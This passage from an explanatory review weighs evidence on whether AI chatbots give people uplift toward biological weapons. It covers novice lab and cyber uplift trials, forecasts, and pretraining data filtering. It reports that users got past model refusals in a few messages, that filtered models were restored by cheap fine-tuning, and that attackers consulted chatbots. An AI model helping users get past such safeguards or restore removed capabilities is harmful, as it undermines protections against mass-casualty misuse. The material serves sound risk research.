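Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND dispute that tacit knowledge is a barrier at all. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they draw on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and on past efforts to document how to produce viruses, to identify what makes a goal-directed technical project succeed. They argue that a language model can put those elements into words. They then tested three models from 2024 in conversations about a case that involved producing a live virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

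The Norwegian case shows that a person without professional training can have murderous intent, patience and the ability to teach himself difficult chemistry. But he did it in 2011, without a language model, so the case can't show how much AI adds. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and there is no count of the people who tried something similar and gave up. Chemicals also behave more predictably than living organisms, which is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge matters so much in biology. The conversations show that the models could produce good instructions, but not whether a beginner could carry them out, which is the point in dispute.

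Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but object to grouping it with ordinary bench skills under one name, because this makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. Their estimates of how long each skill takes to learn draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
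| Carrying out a written method in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a method to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. A reader with laboratory experience complained similarly in a comment under Olvera's essay that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the handling it describes.

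This reply establishes that tacit knowledge is not a single barrier, and that a motivated beginner could learn the easier skills in weeks or months. It leaves open whether those skills are enough. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, but nobody can responsibly demonstrate that in public, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of local adaptation puts some of the necessary work in the lower rows of the table. Students also learn in equipped laboratories, from teachers who correct them, on exercises that are known to work. Someone working in secret would have none of these, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues few novices finished the core tasks even in a proper laboratory. Jia and colleagues defer the question of how far AI changes any of this to a later article.

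### The internet as a baseline

A separate objection is that chatbots mostly repeat what a search engine would find. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential version of this argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the few studies then available and checked whether each had compared AI with the internet.

In a study that alarmed many readers in 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a pandemic. The researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had not compared the chatbots with the internet alone. Later work made that comparison. RAND assigned 45 people with varied expertise to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the plans of those with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biology PhDs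 and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully publish its methods. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. They added that information is only one part of a process that also requires materials, specialised skills and a laboratory, and they called for research on the whole process.

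The claim about information is now weaker. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect, and a study of 45 people could easily miss a moderate one. The studies also used models that are now several generations old. Zhang and colleagues later measured a fourfold gain in accuracy over internet access, so models do add something on written tasks. The point about the chain of steps holds up better, because a large gain at one step may do little for the whole.

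The internet is also a rough historical test, because it gave the public far more biological information than earlier generations had, and no wave of attacks followed. By Olvera's count, the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. That is reassuring, but about 25 years without a death is a short record for a rare event. If fatal attacks occur at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 25 years is e^(−25*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.12. The record is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one fatal attack every eight years.

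### Rare intentions and poor weapons

Most people with the skill to do harm don't want to. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, adds that a biological weapon suits hardly any purpose. An attacker can't aim a contagious disease or control its timing, and can't vaccinate supporters without attracting attention. Guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable, and AI also makes them easier to use, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

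The few people who want such a weapon must also keep trying through months of failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that scientists persist with a difficult technique partly because they have watched someone else succeed at it. An isolated beginner who hasn't seen this may reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work.

Two specialists who estimated for Olvera how many people in the US already have the skill and the access differed by more than a hundredfold. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and higher with industry included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one stage of the work is and about whether colleagues would notice a long unauthorised project. With so much disagreement about the number of capable people before AI, nobody can say with confidence how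 many AI has added.

Amodei, quoted in Transformer, replies to the argument from rare intentions that scarcity of skill has kept people who want to commit mass murder separate from those who can. If many people would kill on a large scale given an easy way to do it, making it easier will eventually give one of them the means. A low rate of attacks among biologists therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in the whole population. But this reply doesn't establish that AI provides an easy way, and it does little to explain why an angry person would choose a slow and unreliable weapon. The sceptics' argument is strongest for attackers with ordinary political aims, since a cult that wants to end the world has no reason to mind that a disease spreads uncontrollably.

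### Whether experts would be the first to benefit

Some critics of novice studies argue that people with training will benefit from a better model long before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, a disgruntled scientist could have had dangerous help for years, so a company that waits for novice uplift before adding protections would add them too late. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The 2001 anthrax letters fit this view, since the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent them.

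The reply is that untrained people far outnumber trained ones. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 have the relevant training, and one adult in a million, trained or not, wants to carry out a mass attack. That gives about 100 untrained people with intent and 0.1 trained ones. Untrained people then account for more of the risk if their chance of success is above about a thousandth of an expert's, and experts account for more if it is below that.

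So the objection shows that we can't infer much about how AI affects experts from a finding that it helps novices little, but novice uplift is still worth measuring. Expert uplift needs separate studies, which are harder to run because virologists with different careers differ much more from each other than beginners do. Researchers could get around this by having each expert do matched tasks with and without AI.

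### The National Academies' conclusions

Sceptics often cite *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the National Academies, the leading US scientific advisory body, wrote for the Department of Defense. The study's committee examined biological AI models and assessed three possible misuses.

- Existing tools could design simple biological molecules such as toxins, but the threat would probably be local.
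- They might predict some particular features related to how severe a disease is, but the data and the models were too limited to modify pathogens reliably.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The committee also found that physical production remained a major bottleneck. AI design tools did not necessarily reduce it, though better automated laboratories might. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, agencies should watch for the ability a model could learn from it and reassess the risk if that ability appears.

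The National Academies report supports the sceptics on the gap between a design and a physical product, but not on chatbots, because the study excluded general-purpose language models. The National Academies also said the study was not a threat assessment.

One of the report's findings, on the limits of AI design, was soon out of date. In September 2025, six months after the report came out, scientists announced that they had used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made the viruses, and many were viable, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours. Such viruses do not infect people, and specialists still had to build and test them, so production remained a bottleneck.

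## What trials with non-experts and recorded cases show

The 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI tested planning on paper, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. RAND's participants worked in 15 small teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between teams with and without a language model, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. In OpenAI's trial, biology PhDs with AI gained an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale, and students gained 0.25. These trials are now mainly of historical interest because researchers have since run trials with newer models, including some in real laboratories.

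### Computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten participants came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked either with or without AI, usually on a single coding or design task.

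AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4. The figure of 4.16 given earlier is larger because it is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI. The novices gave about one right answer for every 19 wrong ones without AI, and about one for every five with it. Even with AI, they got about four in five answers wrong, though the questions were hard enough that experts did badly too.

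| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Experts still outscored novices with AI on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

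Long-Form Virology is the only set on which AI gave no advantage. Everyone who attempted it received the published paper behind the task, so no one had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. If they are right, much of a chatbot's value to a beginner lies in finding the right source, as people who think models lower the barrier have argued. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help, so the result may have other causes.

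On most task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test it scored 49%, about twice their score. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. If people add little to a model's written answers, a trial that grades those answers mostly measures the model, much as a benchmark does.

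Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. However, models would have had little reason to refuse many of the questions, because the Virology Capabilities Test excludes overtly hazardous material. The trial also relied on only ten people for the written questions. They knew when they were using AI, which may have made them try harder or feel more hopeful.

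### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A laboratory trial can show whether better answers lead to better work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five participants had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from late 2024.

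On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Groups this small can differ this much by chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

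Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, partly by suggesting how to word a question to the model. This help let the researchers watch people attempt every stage, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret, because a person working in secret would not have it. The researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this mistake, but some users found its long answers a hindrance.

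Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should record in detail how people use AI and where they fail, rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They also recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that there is plenty of room for improvement. But if AI doesn't help much with such a task, hardly anyone in either group succeeds, and the researchers can't tell a small effect from none. This is largely what happened in the next trial.

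### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues, which Active Site ran between June and August 2025, is the largest laboratory trial of novices. Four in five of its 153 participants were undergraduates. Each could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but were not given methods or taught to use the equipment. They had to work out how to reach each goal and then choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

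The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the automated filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself.

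Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, against five of the 76 without it, which gives the ratio of 0.79 quoted earlier. One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two would have raised it to 1.18.

A standard approximation shows where the uncertainty comes from. If *a* of *n* people succeed in one group and *b* of *m* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

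√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

Here that is √(0.250 − 0.013 + 0.200 − 0.013), or about 0.65. For a 95% interval, we divide and multiply the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6, which gives a range from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got 0.24 to 2.62. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from 0.250 (1/4) and 0.200 (1/5), which depend only on the number of successes, so the 144 people who failed do little to narrow the range. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.53 to 1.18, which would rule out a doubling.

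The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. They later calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence about a moderate one.

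Some individual tasks had more successes, so they give a clearer picture.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant in the full sample, though growing cells comes close (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. That comparison is less secure, because AI may have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because a person who gets far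 in a task counts at every step along the way.

The researchers then combined the five tasks in one statistical model, which uses the tasks with many successes to improve the estimates for those with few. The estimated ratio for a typical task was 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is probably the best single estimate of uplift in a laboratory, but the researchers chose the method after seeing the results. The model also assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, which the figures for assembling DNA give some reason to doubt.

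Participants who succeeded at one core task tended to succeed at others. They had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed all three core tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did so. If success at assembling the DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about two in each group would have managed both. A few able or persistent people probably account for most of the complete successes. The earlier example of compounding gains assumed independent stages, so it may overstate how much small improvements at each stage help a whole project, because the extra people who pass one stage with AI may fail at another.

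Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, which people normally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected novices to find this hard, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in writing. The result counts against the view that manual laboratory skill is always a high barrier. But it partly reflects how much the ordinary internet already helps novices, which leaves less room for AI to make a difference on this kind of task.

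Participants with AI came to rate it less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Better training in using the models might have produced more uplift, although this group had already received more training than most of the public gets.

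The trial may also overestimate or underestimate what an attacker could do. The laboratory was ready to use, the materials were at hand and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks. The models also changed during the trial. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

### How much of the failure was manual

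The low success rate at assembling DNA seemed to support the sceptics. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most people appeared to know what to do but be unable to carry it out in the laboratory.

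*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, who compared those requests with the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had asked for several possible materials, only some of which were right, and then used a wrong combination. In their last attempts, 27 participants used the wrong materials and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

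| People with AI | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |
| Failed despite a workable plan | 44 | 17 |

In the original figures, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed appeared to have failed at the laboratory work. In the reanalysis, only 17 of the 48 had a workable plan, and the other 31 had plans that could not have worked however skilled they were. This greatly weakens the claim that manual skill was the main obstacle for this task. But manual skill still matters, because 59% of all the people with a workable plan failed.

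The 41% figure probably overstates how often the others would have succeeded with a better plan, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general. Some of those with bad plans would have failed in the laboratory anyway. The internet group also succeeded about as often as the AI group at this task, so models' mistakes can't be the whole reason that novices find it hard, though they can help explain why AI gave no advantage.

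The mid-2025 models tended to make the same kind of mistake as their users, often recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method, whereas 2026 models recommend the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the newer models were more accurate and handled badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know the right terms or which details to include.

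A rough calculation suggests that better advice might have doubled the share of the AI group that assembled the DNA, from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan and that 41% of them then succeeded, which gives about 25 people. The gain for the whole sequence would be smaller, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. The estimate is generous for the reasons above, and only a new trial can show how novices would do with the newer models.

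### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing all core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
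|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Prediction of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, although they knew the laboratory work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone expected AI to help more than it did, so experts learned something from the trial.

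The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for a surprising result, but it is reasonable given how few people completed the core tasks and how many other things affect the risk.

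They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This increase was smaller than the fivefold difference between the groups because the risk also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, and because novices would still face other obstacles. No trial can check such an estimate, so it is useful mainly for showing what the people who made it would believe if the evidence changed.

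The median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were actually repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many of the older models' mistakes newer models avoid. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, so their error on benchmarks doesn't tell us whether they will overestimate or underestimate future laboratory results.

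### A comparison from cybersecurity

If AI helped novices so little mainly because the work required manual skill, it should help much more with difficult work done entirely on a computer. Cyberattacks are a good test of this. RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026 in which 157 participants, about half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks, each with several linked stages (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

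AI's effect on whether people completed whole attacks was mostly insignificant, and hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and gave them the confidence to continue. Similarly, AI users in the laboratory trial made more progress in the early and middle steps than in final results.

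So novices can fail at a long task even if it requires no manual skill, and they may do so because they choose a bad approach, overlook a mistake or give up. This makes the laboratory results weaker evidence that something specific to biology limits how much AI can help, but it also supports the sceptics' broader point that help with separate steps does not necessarily produce a finished result.

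The comparison is imperfect because the AI in the cyber trial still had its safeguards. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three more messages to get past them. The models were from 2025, like those in the laboratory trial, and included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Attackers who used chatbots

Unlike trials with volunteers, criminal cases involve people who intended harm. On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said later that month that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him already public information, along with warnings against harmful acts. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

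Such statements show that a person with violent intent consulted a chatbot, but not that he would have failed without it. Both attacks involved conventional explosives, which people were making long before chatbots existed, and both men could have looked for the same information with a search engine. The cases are relevant to biological weapons mainly because they show that attackers do use chatbots and that warnings do not always stop them.

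The number of such cases is also a poor measure of uplift. More than a billion people now use AI, so investigators will find chatbots in more and more suspects' records, as they already find web searches, even if the chatbots add nothing. Investigators can also miss conversations with a privately run model, and they may never learn of an attempt that failed because of bad advice. A useful record would include what the person already knew, what the model told them and whether they acted on it. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity in cybersecurity, where they say the first real cases have appeared. A similar record for weapons cases would need strict limits on who could read it.

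### Which trial would settle the matter

The laboratory trials published so far tested 2025 models. In November 2026 Reflection AI reported a small planning trial with 2026 models, but the participants had no laboratory. The company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve, and SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists controlled uplift studies among the group's current research.

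The most useful next step would be to give the same laboratory tasks to new novices with current models. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, a trial with about 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same probability would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the size of the 2025 trial. A repeat of the same size as the 2025 trial could detect a dramatic effect from 2026 models, but it could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

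A third group, given a correct written plan from an expert but no AI, would help explain the result. If its members mostly failed, the obstacle would be carrying out the work, and better written advice from AI would not remove it. If they did much better than the internet group, the obstacle would be planning, and 2026 models could probably already remove much of it. The 2025 trial could not separate these possibilities, so the reanalysis had to use notebooks to distinguish them.

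The trial should also include people with some training, such as biology students who have worked in a laboratory, because novices' results don't predict theirs well. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors argues, in a piece for METR, which evaluates AI models, that researchers should start testing designs for expert trials now because recruiting experts and judging new research are both difficult.

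Such trials are hard to run for other reasons too. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies or were running them. They found that models can change partway through a study, that participants differ widely in how well they use AI, and that so many ordinary tools now include AI that it is hard to arrange a group without it. Suggested remedies include fixed versions of the models, shared sets of tasks, and training that brings everyone to a similar level. Some of these have drawbacks. For example, a fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

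Three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed were not expected to become public because of commercial or security concerns. The published record will look too reassuring if researchers mainly withhold alarming results, and too worrying if they mainly withhold dull ones. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, but researchers could publish a trial's existence, size and main result without the dangerous details.

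Finding people who can run a large trial is harder than paying for one. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Trials are also slow, and four new leading models came out while this one was under way. The METR article proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside faster tests of each new model. That schedule suits models whose safeguards a company can tighten later much better than models it cannot withdraw.

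Even a large trial with current models would show only whether AI helps people carry out harmless versions of laboratory work. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, and volunteers in a supplied laboratory don't have to obtain materials secretly or hide their work. To estimate the risk of an attack, governments would have to combine the trial's results with evidence about those obstacles and about how many people want to attempt one.

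## The case for restricting training data

Supporters of restricting training data want a safeguard that still works after a developer has released a model and can no longer change it. They argue that a model can't give users dangerous information it was never trained on.

Refusals and automated filters are meant to keep users from reaching dangerous knowledge that remains in a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open-weight models, argues that developers should start by keeping that knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is little help in making one, even if it never refuses a question. Someone who steals a filtered model, or downloads it and trains away its refusals, still gets a model with the same gaps in its knowledge. The paper behind the post, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien,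 Casper and colleagues, 2025), adds that filtering training data could also help companies that keep their weights private, because the classifiers that screen requests are unlikely to stop every attack.

The argument is strongest for harms that require precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no particular knowledge to be abusive, but learns scientific facts from a small subset of documents that a developer can remove. If they are right, weapons knowledge is a relatively good candidate for filtering.

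O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information that a person or a search tool gives it. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but it could be useful in a hosted one, because a company could connect the model to a library of sensitive papers only when a vetted user is asking.

### Text and biological data

People often discuss two proposals as if they were one. The first is that developers of language models should remove text about weapons from their training sets. The second is that governments and data repositories should control access to certain datasets used to train biological AI models, such as measurements of how changes in a virus affect its behaviour.

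A text filter applies only to the models of the developer that chooses to use it. The papers it removes stay in libraries and on the web, where other developers can use them. An access rule restricts the data at its source, so it affects every developer and scientist who wants the data.

The proposals also address different users. Text filtering mainly addresses the help chatbots give novices. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write the main proposal for data controls, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the concern behind those controls is biological AI models, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Biological models mainly help people with training. A trial in which chatbots do little for novices, or a text filter that works, is therefore weak evidence about the value of data controls.

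### How developers filter text

A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Running a large language model over all of them would also be very expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues used a cheap first pass followed by a more careful one.

1. **Keyword list.** A program checks each document for about 6,000 terms that are typical of the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in without further review. About 92% of documents in the main training set passed at this point.
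2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain unwanted material. The developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain the listed words, such as news reports about an outbreak, from being removed. In the final stage of training, the keyword list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier reduced the share removed to 5.0%. It needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But it can't catch harmful documents that contain none of the listed words, because it only checks documents that the keyword list has flagged.

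A filter can keep harmful text or remove useful text, and changing its threshold reduces one error but increases the other. As an invented example, suppose a training set has a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful and 50,000 are harmless biology. Suppose also that three quarters of the harmless documents the filter removes are biology, since those look most like the harmful ones.

| Threshold | Harmful text caught | Harmless text removed | Harmful documents left in | Harmless documents lost | Share of harmless biology lost |
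|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 | 30% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 75% |

Even at the middle setting, the filter discards about 21 harmless documents for each harmful one, because harmful documents are so rare. It removes only 2% of all harmless text but nearly a third of the harmless biology text. The strict setting removes 40 more harmful documents, but also almost 30,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a model could learn from those 40, which a document count doesn't measure.

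Real filters seem to lose text in the same area. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic with a classifier for CBRN material. The main loss from filtering too aggressively was in chemistry and biology, but the researchers found no significant loss at a well-chosen threshold.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to tell in advance whether a filter would work. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on these examples, on a measure that counts both harmful documents missed and harmless ones wrongly flagged. Another classifier, which needed less computation, scored 0.94. Yet a filter that applied this second classifier and then the more accurate one did not reduce the trained model's harmful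 knowledge. Chen and colleagues think real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that its filter works.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered their main training set, skipping the classifier and dropping every document that the keyword list flagged. Most benchmark scores barely changed, and EleutherAI concluded that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little. That conclusion may be too optimistic for biology, because the benchmarks mostly covered general knowledge and reasoning and could easily miss a loss that a working biologist would notice. O'Brien and colleagues also warn of effects that standard benchmarks would not detect.

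*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models can learn from short passages inside long documents, so a developer who removes whole documents to catch those passages also loses a lot of harmless text. Removing only the passages could avoid much of that loss. The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the idea by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

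Filtering also gives every user the same model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer that wanted to offer a vetted laboratory a version trained on virology would have to train a second model, and for a leading model that would be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tried confining knowledge of each sensitive subject to a removable part of the model, so that one training run produces versions with and without it. Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

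Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same techniques can suppress other information, and that a simple keyword filter is well suited to removing a particular historical event. This is a reason to want to know what developers remove, though not a reason to keep weapons material in. Outsiders currently know very little. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), but EleutherAI complains that no company has explained its method, how much it removed or what difference it made. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about training. They have one good reason for caution, since a full list of removed documents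 would show attackers what to read, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs. But a company could publish the categories, the share of text removed and the effect on test scores without that risk.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Some developers of biological AI models already leave out viral data voluntarily. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein-design model, omits many viral proteins. Both models do poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

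These developers had to guess what to exclude. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, told Axios there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. Anyone who finds the excluded data online can also fine-tune a released model on them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored the missing abilities of their own filtered models for about $80 or less.

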